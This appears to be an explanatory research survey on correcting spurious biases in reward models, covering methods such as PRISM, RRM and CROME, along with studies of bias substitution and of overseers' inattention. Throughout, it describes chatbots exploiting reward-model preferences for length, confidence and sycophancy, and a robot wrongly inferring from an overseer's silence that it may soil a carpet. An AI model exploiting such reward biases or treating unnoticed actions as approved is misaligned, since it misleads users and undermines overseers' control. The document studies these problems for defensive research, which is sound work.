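The simplest way to decide what is irrelevant is for the developer to say so. Wang and colleagues start with a named attribute, such as length, and sort the answers into bins by that attribute. They then penalise the reward model if its scores are distributed differently in different bins, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) that Veitch and colleagues used:

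loss = preference loss + λ × Σ MMD(scores in one bin, scores in another)

The sum covers every pair of bins. Wang and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance but acknowledge that the penalty enforces only a necessary condition for it. They also note that the "true" causes in their method are whatever the user believes them to be.

The penalty has two versions. The unconditional version compares all answers in each bin. The conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred answers, and rejected ones only with rejected ones.

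The researchers tested the method on sycophancy by planting a bias. Each question ended with the user suggesting an answer but expressing doubt. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer 80 per cent of the time and in front of the rejected answer otherwise. They then trained chatbots on the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, 93 per cent of questions had the phrase in all 50 answers. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 63 per cent and the conditional penalty reduced it to 20 per cent.

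The conditional version probably did better because the researchers knew which answer was correct before they added the phrase, so the label influenced the text. In that case, Veitch and colleagues' rule is to compare answers that have the same label. The experiment is also a mild test of sycophancy, because the template makes the user's suggestion correct. It shows that the penalty can suppress a verbal habit, but not that it stops a chatbot from endorsing false claims.

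Which version of the penalty worked better depended on the task. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to judge whether reviews were positive, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular subject. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty cut a measure of the bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71 to 99 per cent. For film reviews that mentioned music, it cut the bias from 13.5 to 2.9 but lowered accuracy from 74 to 56 per cent. On the same film reviews, the unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88 per cent but cut the bias only to 9.5.

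Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty to 60 demographic groups. On questions that only hinted at a person's group, the unconditional version reduced average discrimination from 0.224 to 0.107 on their scale. A developer can easily name race as irrelevant to most decisions, but a patient's age might be medically relevant in one of their test questions, which is about whether to give the patient priority for a kidney transplant. The developer would have to decide whether to penalise the influence of age there.

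### Penalising several attributes at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handle several attributes together. Their method, PRISM, measures length and variety of vocabulary with simple programs, and has GPT-4o rate other attributes, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. The training loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(score gap − λ₁ × similarity) + λ₂ × Σ_j (correlation between score and attribute j)²

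Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns a score gap into a Bradley-Terry probability. The similarity is 1 if the two answers match on every listed attribute and falls towards 0 as they diverge. When the answers are similar, the reward model needs a larger score gap for the same loss, so it learns slightly more from pairs in which the listed attributes cannot explain the preference. At the highest setting in the paper, λ₁ = 0.1, a matched pair with equal scores produces a gradient only 5 per cent larger than a very different pair does. The last term penalises any overall correlation between the scores and each attribute.

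PRISM scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model built on a language model of the same size and 87.0 for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, a second test, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But as with the MMD penalty, a correlation near zero does not guarantee invariance. In the hardest comparisons, where a plain correct answer competes with a more elaborate wrong one, PRISM was right only 46.9 per cent of the time, and five of the 12 other models did better.

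GPT-4o also rates creativity and helpfulness. If the penalty applies to every attribute it rates, as the formula implies, the reward model is penalised for scoring helpful answers higher. Penalising a long list of attributes is convenient, but someone still has to check that each one is irrelevant.

The newest method, *BiasReducer*, corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. In the last step of many reward models, the program multiplies a list of internal numbers by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results. Liu and Miao's team trained a second network to find the direction, C, in which those internal numbers change with an attribute such as length. They then remove some or all of the weight in that direction:

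new weights = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

For example, if w is (3, 4) and the length direction is (1, 0), λ = 1 gives (0, 4) and λ = 0.5 gives (1.5, 4). The team picks the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a fixed amount.

The available corrections cover named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and emoji. For each new set of answers, the program chooses which corrections to apply, favouring attributes that the scores depend on strongly and whose correction would change the scores a lot. Applying several corrections raised average accuracy on the Chatbot Arena comparisons from 33 to 51 per cent. The team also used one corrected reward model to train a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B. The chatbot's answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 when it was trained with the original reward model, and a separate AI judge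 rated their quality slightly higher.

The program can choose corrections without data on which answers people prefer, which makes the method easy to apply. But scores sometimes should depend strongly on an attribute. If many of the new questions asked for tables, for example, the scores should depend on formatting, but the program might remove its effect.

### Paraphrases that should score alike

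Some methods treat any change that preserves meaning as irrelevant, so nobody has to name the irrelevant attributes. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with reWordBench, which alters the RewardBench questions and answers in 28 ways. Srivastava and colleagues describe these alterations as including paraphrasing, adding quotation marks, translating the text into Spanish and back, and renaming the variables in a program. A reward model should still pick the better answer after such changes. Wu's team also trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores.

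Other researchers have since applied the same principle. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a reward model's internals for signs that harmless edits will change its scores, and corrects this instability without retraining. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) checks for length bias by comparing the scores of rewrites that have the same content but different lengths.

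Two responses can mean the same thing and still differ in ways people care about. A beginner, for example, might strongly prefer a plain explanation to one full of jargon, even if both make the same points. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that paraphrasing responses for training may accidentally change their content, and that the changes it makes may not resemble the spurious features present when the reward model is in use.

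### Answers to the wrong question

With their method, RRM, Liu and colleagues identify irrelevant attributes by pairing answers with different questions. They define an "artifact" as anything that makes an answer win regardless of the question, such as its length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. When an answer is paired with the wrong question, its artifacts remain but most of its real merit disappears.

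For each question, the program borrows the answers from two other questions chosen at random. It now has two answers on the topic and four off it, and labels new pairs by a simple rule:

- If one answer is on topic and the other is off topic, the on-topic answer wins. There are eight such pairs.
- If both answers are off topic, they tie. There are six such pairs.

The eight pairs with a winner balance the artifacts, because originally preferred and originally rejected answers appear equally often as winners and as losers. Suppose bold type appears in 80 per cent of preferred answers and 40 per cent of rejected answers in the original data. In the new pairs, it appears in 60 per cent of both winners and losers. The rule assumes that even a rejected answer to a question is better than an answer to a different question.

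Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach the reward model anything. The researchers took a random half of them and kept the pairs for which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original data gave 2.4 million training examples.

RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61 to 84.15 per cent. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5 to 65.6, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts have less influence on mathematics and coding. They also added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers before training. When they later used the reward models to choose among answers, RRM favoured answers with this phrase less than the ordinary model did.

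The ties contributed little. Removing them from the reward model's training data lowered the length-adjusted win rate of a chatbot trained on that model only from 52.5 to 51.7 per cent, and slightly raised the chatbot's overall score on another test, from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of RRM's benefit therefore seems to come from the pairs that have a winner.

### Listing what matters

CROME, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, uses a language model to list what matters for each question and aims to make the reward model ignore everything else. This avoids having to list every possible spurious feature, which would be impossible.

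In one example, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the question and two answers and lists five attributes that should affect the rating: accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

The language model then rewrites the answers, changing one attribute at a time. For instance, it makes the rejected answer more accurate by explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat. The original and the rewrite become a new training pair, with the rewrite labeled as better. The language model also makes the preferred answer worse in one attribute at a time, and in those pairs the original is labeled as better. Both kinds of pairs teach the reward model to respond to the listed attributes.

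Rewriting an answer to change one attribute often changes others. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer. To train the reward model not to reward these incidental changes, the program pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In one example, the question is about RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices, and both answers are about the themes of a seventeenth-century play. Neither answer helps with the question, so the reward model should score them equally however much they differ in length or style.

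The training loss combines the two kinds of example:

loss = Σ −log σ(d) + λ × Σ −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The first sum covers the original comparisons, the upgrades and the downgrades, where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. The second covers the ties, where d is the gap between the two tied answers' scores. The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would reward large gaps, but its description of the method matches the version here. Each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, a tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal, 0.81 if they differ by 1 and 1.55 if they differ by 3.

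The program generates about 20 new examples for every original comparison, then discards those that an ordinary reward model already handles well. It keeps a tie only if the ordinary model showed a clear bias, giving one of the answers more than a 70 per cent chance of winning.

### CROME's results

The main experiments compared reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model from Google. The figures are percentages of comparisons in which the reward model picked the correct answer:

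| Test | Ordinary reward model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench 2, following precise instructions | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |

CROME beat RRM by 5.3 points on average and by 12.4 points on safety. The fourth row is direct evidence that CROME relies less on length. Giving RRM 50 per cent more data, to match the resources CROME uses for rewriting, did not close the gap. For reward models that score each answer separately instead of comparing two at once, CROME's average lead was only 2.0 points, and it did 3.3 points worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

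CROME also beat RRM on 21 of the 23 reWordBench alterations tested, with an average gain of about 9 points. The gains were largest on prompts designed to trick a model into favouring harmful answers. But CROME did 31 points worse than RRM when the researchers added the losing program to the end of the winning one, where it would never run.

The improvement on length carried over only partly to chatbots. A chatbot trained with CROME won 59.9 per cent of comparisons after adjusting for length, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained with the ordinary reward model, but its answers were only about 4 per cent shorter.

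The researchers also compared different kinds of machine-made tie. As well as ties under an unrelated question, they tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase. They also tried "aligned" ties, in which the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one but keep its own style. The figures show the difference from RRM in percentage points:

| Training data added | RewardBench | Difficult chat questions | reWordBench |
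|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades and downgrades only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| The same, plus unrelated-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| The same, plus paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| The same, plus aligned ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |

The upgrades and downgrades account for most of the gain, so teaching the reward model what matters did more than teaching it what to ignore. The unrelated-question ties raised the RewardBench score by 1.9 points, mainly by improving results on difficult chat questions, but lowered the reWordBench score by 1.1 points. On RewardBench, neither paraphrase ties nor aligned ties by themselves beat upgrades and downgrades alone, although the paper's text says that every kind of tie did.

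### Whose indifference does the reward model learn?

CROME's judgement about what is irrelevant comes from a language model's list and a rule about unrelated questions, not from overseers saying what they don't care about. Even its original comparisons come from UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. In the 2025 preprint, Srivastava and colleagues say that the language model identifies the causal attributes. In the final version, they more cautiously describe them as attributes that are relevant or that the language model "deems to be" so.

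The list depends partly on which language model writes it. Across 50 questions, the lists from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B-IT shared an average of between 3.5 and 3.7 of their five attributes. When Gemma wrote both the lists and the rewrites, CROME averaged 85.2 per cent on RewardBench, 2.7 points lower than with Gemini but still higher than RRM.

One objection is that CROME only copies the language model's own preferences into the reward model. Srivastava and colleagues reply that the reward model outperformed Gemini, the language model that helped train it. The reward model scored 87.9 per cent on RewardBench, while Gemini scored 85.0 when it judged the answers directly. This is good evidence that the method does more than copy, but weaker evidence that the list matches what overseers care about, because RewardBench reflects the choices of the people who built it. In one of its questions,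 a user wants help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, and the answer marked correct declines to help. CROME chose the answer that included a draft, as many users would.

The rewriting could also introduce new spurious features. The researchers found that winners and losers differed less in length after rewriting than in the original data. GPT-4.1 mini rated the upgraded answers no more sycophantic than the originals. In a third check, upgraded answers refused dangerous requests 21.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17.2 per cent for the preferred answers in the original data. The researchers treat this as proof that CROME can adjust a model's caution, but the standard deviations were 13.3 and 9.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

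Relevance also depends on the question, so CROME writes a new list of relevant attributes for each one. In the global warming example, format counted because the user had asked for a table. The lists can still miss an explicit request. When a user asked for a 100-word article about learning JavaScript, neither Gemini nor Gemma listed length. CROME's low score for following precise instructions on RewardBench 2 is consistent with such omissions, but that part of the benchmark has only 160 questions, and CROME got three fewer right than the ordinary reward model.

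The reward model can still learn to use length when length is left off the list, because the original comparisons remain in the training data. Some of them may count against articles that were far too long, but the original comparisons also contain the general bias towards long answers. The unrelated-question ties do not fully remove this bias, because they train the model only to give no reward for length when both answers are off topic. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson similarly, saying that a reward model should reward bullet points only if the content is relevant to the question, but such a model could still favour bullet points in every relevant answer.

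### What ties from people would add

Imagine a reward model that first checks whether an answer is on topic. If not, the score is zero, and if so, the score is the number of words. This model has a severe length bias, but most of the machine-made examples in RRM would not reveal it:

| Training example | Label | Does the word-counting model agree? |
|---|---|---|
| One answer on topic, one off topic | The on-topic answer wins | Yes |
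| Two off-topic answers | Tie | Yes |
| Two on-topic answers from the original data | The longer answer wins about 60% of the time | About 60% of the time |
| Two on-topic answers, one twice as long, that a person judged equally good | Tie | No |

Only the last row provides evidence that this person gave no credit for extra length in an answer to this question. Among the automated methods, aligned ties come closest to providing this evidence, and they produced the largest gain on reWordBench, but they depend on a language model to make the two answers equally good.

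Neither RRM nor CROME trains on pairs of responses that people judged equally good. RRM's original dataset excluded pairs with similar ratings, where ratings were available, because its builders considered the labels on those pairs more likely to be wrong. Where the ratings came from people, the excluded pairs may have been the best available evidence of which differences those people did not care about.

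Letting people mark two responses as tied could also teach the reward model when an attribute matters. Readers might judge a 100-word and a 200-word explanation of photosynthesis equally good, but reject the longer one when the question asks for 100 words. Training on both judgements would preserve this distinction, whereas a blanket penalty on length would favour the shorter explanation in both cases.

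Machine-made ties are cheap, and Srivastava and colleagues estimate that generating 600,000 rewritten answers cost about 120 dollars. These ties also don't depend on raters, whose biases can keep them from calling a tie. A developer could use both methods by having a language model write pairs of answers that differ in one attribute, and asking people to compare only the pairs whose answers get very different scores from the reward model. If people call a tie, the gap in scores is probably a bias to remove. If they consistently prefer one answer, the attribute may matter for that question.

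## When removing one feature shifts reliance to another

Suppose overseers rate a long answer and a short one with the same content as equally good, and the developer correctly concludes that length does not matter. Removing length from the reward model can still make the chatbot worse, because training will keep pushing the chatbot towards everything else the reward model rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, studies this problem. The title refers to a correction that reduces one bias but shifts training pressure onto another.

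Reward models have several biases, so removing one can shift optimisation pressure to another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The models also favoured particular models' styles and were influenced by the order of the answers.

Some of these features, such as length and confidence, are linked. Language models often write more when they are uncertain because hedges take up space. A chatbot under pressure to be brief can therefore drop its hedges, which also makes its answers sound more confident, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

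### Checking one set of answers and training on another

Developers usually check a reward model on a fixed collection of questions and answers, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues call this the audit distribution. After training, the chatbot writes its own answers, which form the policy-induced distribution (a "policy" is a system's way of choosing what to do). The two distributions can differ greatly, and users see only the chatbot's own answers.

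Training normally starts from an existing chatbot and penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(score / β)

A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 7.4 when β is 1 and by about 2.7 when β is 2. The result depends on the starting chatbot as well as the reward model. If the starting chatbot's short answers are usually its confident ones, training that favours short answers will also favour confident ones.

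### Subtracting a feature

A developer can measure how much a reward model relies on each feature by fitting a weighted sum to its scores on the audit data:

score ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + g₃ × correctness

The weights that fit best are the model's linear reliance. To remove length, the developer subtracts its part of the sum:

new score = old score − g₁ × length

If the developer refits the weights on the same data, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The correction will therefore always pass a check on the data that produced it.

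If the true relationship between the score and the removed feature is curved, the correction depends on the audit data. In one of the paper's simulations, the score was U-shaped in that feature (length, for example). The measured reliance was 1.0 when the audit used answers of average length and −1.4 when it used mostly short ones. Subtracting a negative amount rewards length, so the two audits led to opposite corrections of the same reward model. The correction based on average-length answers lowered the true reward by 0.10, and the one based on mostly short answers raised it by 0.14.

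### Possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by whether it raises or lowers the true reward of the trained chatbot's answers, and whether any other spurious feature of those answers shifts on average.

| True reward | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
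| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A developer who measures only quality will see an improvement and can easily mistake contaminated success for success. Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong or because the feature carried useful information.

### Four chatbots with identical audit scores

The paper's main theorem is that no score calculated from the audit data can separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the audit includes the true reward of every answer. The proof applies one reward model and one correction to four different starting chatbots. With names added to the paper's numbered features, the reward functions are:

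true reward = correctness

learned reward = length + confidence + correctness

corrected reward = confidence + correctness

In the starting chatbots' answers, each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Confidence and correctness are uncorrelated, but either may be correlated with length. If β is 1, the averages after training are

confidence = weight on confidence + (correlation with length × weight on length)

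correctness = weight on correctness + (correlation with length × weight on length)

Rewarding length therefore also raises any feature that tends to go with it. Before the correction all three weights are 1. Afterwards the weight on length is 0, so both averages are 1 for every chatbot:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Average confidence, before and after correction | Average correctness, before and after correction | Outcome |
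|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the developer was right that length is irrelevant and removed exactly the right amount of it, yet correctness fell by a third. This chatbot's longer answers tended to be more correct, so rewarding length had been raising correctness indirectly.

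The audit can't reveal any of this because its answers, old scores, new scores and true rewards are the same in all four cases, so any calculation on them gives the same result. The cases differ only in which features go together in the starting chatbot's answers, and the audit answers come from somewhere else. Adding more questions or measuring more features would not help unless the new answers came from the starting chatbot.

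The word "substitution" doesn't fit the table well, because confidence falls in both rows where it changes. The paper's definition counts a shift in either direction, so a length correction that also made a chatbot less overconfident would count as contaminated. However, the proof also works if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5. Removing length then raises confidence from 0.5 to 1, which is closer to the problem the paper describes.

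The theorem also doesn't establish how often audit scores mislead developers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xueru Wen and colleagues in which accuracy on RewardBench predicted results fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when reward models were used to choose among finished answers and 0.61 when they were used to train a chatbot. A developer who audits the starting chatbot's own answers and knows β can also estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer in proportion to e^(score / β). This works poorly if training favours answers that the starting chatbot rarely writes.

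### The length penalty experiment

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, with a penalty on length:

training reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, every extra 100 tokens lowers an answer's score by 8 points. The researchers tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, and trained four times at each setting, changing only the random seed. In each run, the chatbot repeatedly wrote four answers to a question, and training favoured the answers that scored above the average for the four.

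They then tested the chatbots on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the chatbots have to write their own answers. The chatbots also stated how likely each TriviaQA answer was to be right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
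| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

At λ = 8 the chatbots were wrong more often, more confident, and worse at signalling which answers to trust. Their MMLU scores stayed about the same, so they had not become less capable in general. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original chatbot on every accuracy and confidence measure, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

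The evidence that pressure moved to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence was responsible. They also did not measure refusals, which would count as wrong answers, though they think refusals are unlikely to have increased. The experiment used one chatbot and one reward model. The 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 per cent.

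The size of the penalty matters too. A tie between a long answer and a short one supports a reward that ignores length, whereas a large penalty favours short answers. At λ = 8 the answers became shorter than before training. At λ = 4 they stayed near their original length, and the fall in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against heavy penalties than against making a reward model ignore length.

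Sycophancy did not clearly change, although the researchers had some reason to expect it to. They analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. But when a user challenged a correct answer, the chatbots abandoned it 58 per cent of the time at λ = 0, 65 per cent at λ = 4 and 60 per cent at λ = 8.

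### Retesting two length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models. Zeyu Huang and colleagues fit a curve of score against length across all answers, then subtract it. Fein and colleagues remove the length direction from a reward model's internal numbers, much as *BiasReducer* does. For each question, a small chatbot wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the highest-scoring one.

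On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Huang's correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. That figure pools the answers to every question, but a reward model only has to choose between answers to the same question. Within questions, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. An invented example shows how a pooled correlation can hide a preference:

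| Question | Length of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 3 |
| A | 200 words | 1 |
| B | 300 words | 4 |
| B | 400 words | 2 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero. But the shorter answer to each question scores 2 points higher, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to give short answers.

After Huang's correction, four of the five reward models scored shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval question higher, and all five scored longer answers higher on mathematics problems. The effects on quality were small and mixed. An automatic judge that adjusts for length rated the corrected choices above the originals for two reward models and below them for two, with no clear difference for the fifth. All five results were within 2 percentage points of an even split. The largest loss was in mathematics, where one reward model's accuracy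 fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. The researchers used a standard correction strength, and tuning it for each reward model might have improved the results.

The correction by Fein and colleagues did better. It weakened the correlation within AlpacaEval questions for all five reward models. The judge preferred its choices to those made with no correction 51.5 to 54.4 per cent of the time for four of the models, but only 46.2 per cent of the time for the fifth. Correcting one feature can help, at least on this measure. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison of the two methods would be useful. The retest did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so it can't show whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

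### The review of 30 papers

The team reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models or preference training and found none with enough evidence to establish success as the team defines it.

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved, but with too few measurements of other spurious features | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the effect on the trained chatbot's quality | 13 |

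For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence of failure comes from the team's own retest. The second row includes RRM and CROME. CROME came closer than most because it tracked length and refusals, but none of the 30 works measured how confident the trained chatbot's answers were. PRISM is in the last row because its near-zero correlations come from a fixed test.

A lack of evidence does not show failure, because the standard is hard to meet. It requires a list of spurious features and measurements showing that reliance did not shift to any of the others after one was removed. Tracking more features also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent measurements, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a shift that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. Lamparth and colleagues chose not to adjust for this because they preferred false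 alarms to missed substitutions.

The review also found earlier signs of the same problem. Yuchun Miao and colleagues reported in 2025 that chatbots trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, this time by refusing too often. Zhiheng Li and colleagues found in 2023 that stopping an image recognition model from using one misleading cue could make it rely more on another. However, a 2026 study by Mohammad Beigi and colleagues found that training a chatbot to exploit either length or sycophancy increased both, which suggests that reducing one might sometimes reduce the other.

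### Using several indifference signals together

If a developer acts on one indifference signal at a time, each correction may strengthen a bias that the next one has to remove. Removing several features together avoids some of this. In the example with four chatbots, suppose overseers are indifferent to both length and confidence, and the developer subtracts both. Average confidence falls to 0 for every chatbot, while average correctness is still 1. The chatbot in the last row is therefore still less correct than before any correction, when its average was 1.5.

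But the developer can now repair that loss safely, because only correctness remains in the reward. Raising the weight on correctness from 1 to 1.5 brings average correctness back to 1.5 and leaves confidence at 0. If the developer had removed only length, multiplying the corrected reward by 1.5 would restore correctness but also raise confidence from 1 to 1.5.

Removing the known features from a real reward model will not leave only correctness, because the model also contains features nobody has thought to ask about. Lamparth and colleagues say that developers who correct several features should claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". They also warn that linked features can carry useful information. For example, hedging makes an answer longer but may tell the reader that the chatbot is unsure.

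Their main recommendation is to test a correction on the answers it leads a chatbot to produce. A developer can do this cheaply by having the corrected reward model choose among many answers from a fixed chatbot, or more thoroughly with a short training run. They recommend measuring quality along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two starting chatbots from different families. Their other advice covers particular causes of failure:

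- Measure reliance within each question, since pooled figures can hide it.
- Calculate the correction from more than one audit set, such as one that people labelled and one that an AI model labelled.
- Report how widely the scores vary before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as doubling β.
- If quality falls, try removing only part of the feature. If some partial correction beats no correction, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably carrying useful information.

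Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the trained chatbot's true reward and its other spurious features is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly, because they define the outcomes by those two measurements. The measurements are hard to obtain in practice, because developers use reward models mostly for tasks where they can't measure true quality directly, and preference data alone doesn't reveal which features are spurious.

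Indifference signals could help with the list of spurious features, especially if overseers judge the corrected chatbot's answers. But their judgements would need a separate check for accuracy, because research that Lamparth and colleagues cite shows that raters tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers.

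## Inattention mistaken for indifference

A rater who misses a factual error in a confident answer gives the same rating as one who sees the error and doesn't mind it. Merker and colleagues found this problem in demonstrations, which can look the same whether the demonstrator gives a feature zero weight or just wasn't paying attention to it. Silence, ties and approvals are ambiguous in the same way.

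### How much silence is worth

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its overseer doesn't care about the carpet. It then soils the carpet in front of the overseer, who says nothing. Bayes' rule applies as it did for omissions from an explanation, but instead of the probability of mentioning a feature, we use a, the probability that an overseer who cares notices the stain and objects. If a is 0.9, the silence raises the robot's belief in indifference to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 0.96. If a is 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.74.

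Repeated silence is stronger evidence of indifference if each lapse in attention is independent of the last, but someone who never looks at the floor will miss the tenth stain for the same reason as the first. Suppose 300 of 1,000 overseers care about the carpet, but 60 per cent of those 300 never look at it. However long the robot waits, these 180 will stay silent, as will the 700 who are indifferent. The probability the robot assigns to a silent overseer being indifferent can therefore never exceed 700/880, or about 0.80.

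| Stains without an objection | Those who care notice 90% of stains | Those who care notice 20% of stains | 60% of those who care never look, and the rest notice 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 74% | 72% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 78% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 80% |

A robot that overestimates its overseer's attention soon becomes far too confident that the overseer doesn't care. If it assumes that a is 0.9 when the true value is 0.2, then after three silences it puts the probability that the overseer cares at 0.04 per cent instead of the correct 18 per cent.

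The rate of objections doesn't reveal how often overseers notice a stain. If 6 per cent of them object to one, perhaps 30 per cent care and a fifth of those noticed it, or 6 per cent care and all of them noticed. Watching the same people for longer helps a little. If those who have objected once go on to object to one stain in five, the robot can estimate that they notice about 20 per cent of stains. But it learns nothing this way about the people who never look, because they never object.

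### Shoppers who knew about a tax and ignored it

American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take it into account. At a supermarket in Northern California, where the tax was 7.375 per cent, they added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants for three weeks. They compared sales of these products with sales of other toiletries in the same store and with sales in two similar stores nearby.

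Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6 per cent, or 2.2 units a week from a base of 29 in each product category. Shoppers who already allowed for the tax would have had no reason to change what they bought. An ordinary price rise of 7.375 per cent would have cut sales by about 11.7 per cent, judging by how shoppers responded to other price changes. The tags had roughly 65 per cent of that effect, which implies that shoppers normally treat a dollar of tax as if it were 35 cents.

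Ignorance of the tax does not explain this. The researchers questioned 91 customers on their way into the store, and three-quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point. The median customer correctly classified seven out of eight products as taxable or not. Sales also recovered after the tags came down, which suggests that customers had paid more attention to the tax rate because of the tags, rather than learned about it from them.

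A system that learned preferences from these purchases would infer that people mind a dollar of tax about a third as much as a dollar added to the price. Inattention can therefore shrink a learned weight without reducing it to zero.

The new tags may have put some shoppers off for other reasons, as Chetty and colleagues acknowledge, so they also studied beer. Between 1970 and 2003, American states changed two kinds of tax on it, an excise tax that is included in the displayed price and a sales tax that is added only at the till. On average across their estimates, a 1 per cent rise in the total price cut beer consumption by 0.84 per cent when the rise came from the excise tax and by 0.03 per cent when it came from the sales tax. The gap remained when they measured changes over three years, so repeatedly paying the tax did not seem to correct the error.

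Ignoring a tax costs shoppers little, though. By the paper's calculation, someone who spends $1,000 on a product and ignores a 10 per cent tax may lose only about $5 in welfare, because they would have bought nearly as much even if they had noticed it. Shoppers' behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how often people miss something serious.

### Radiologists who missed a tumour

Better evidence about serious oversights comes from medicine. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews research on people who fail to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. In the best-known medical study, by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched five sets of CT images for lung nodules. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. Eye tracking showed that more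 than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Looking at something does not guarantee noticing it, which is a problem for robots that infer what is acceptable from where an overseer looks, as in Anand and Saisubramanian's work.

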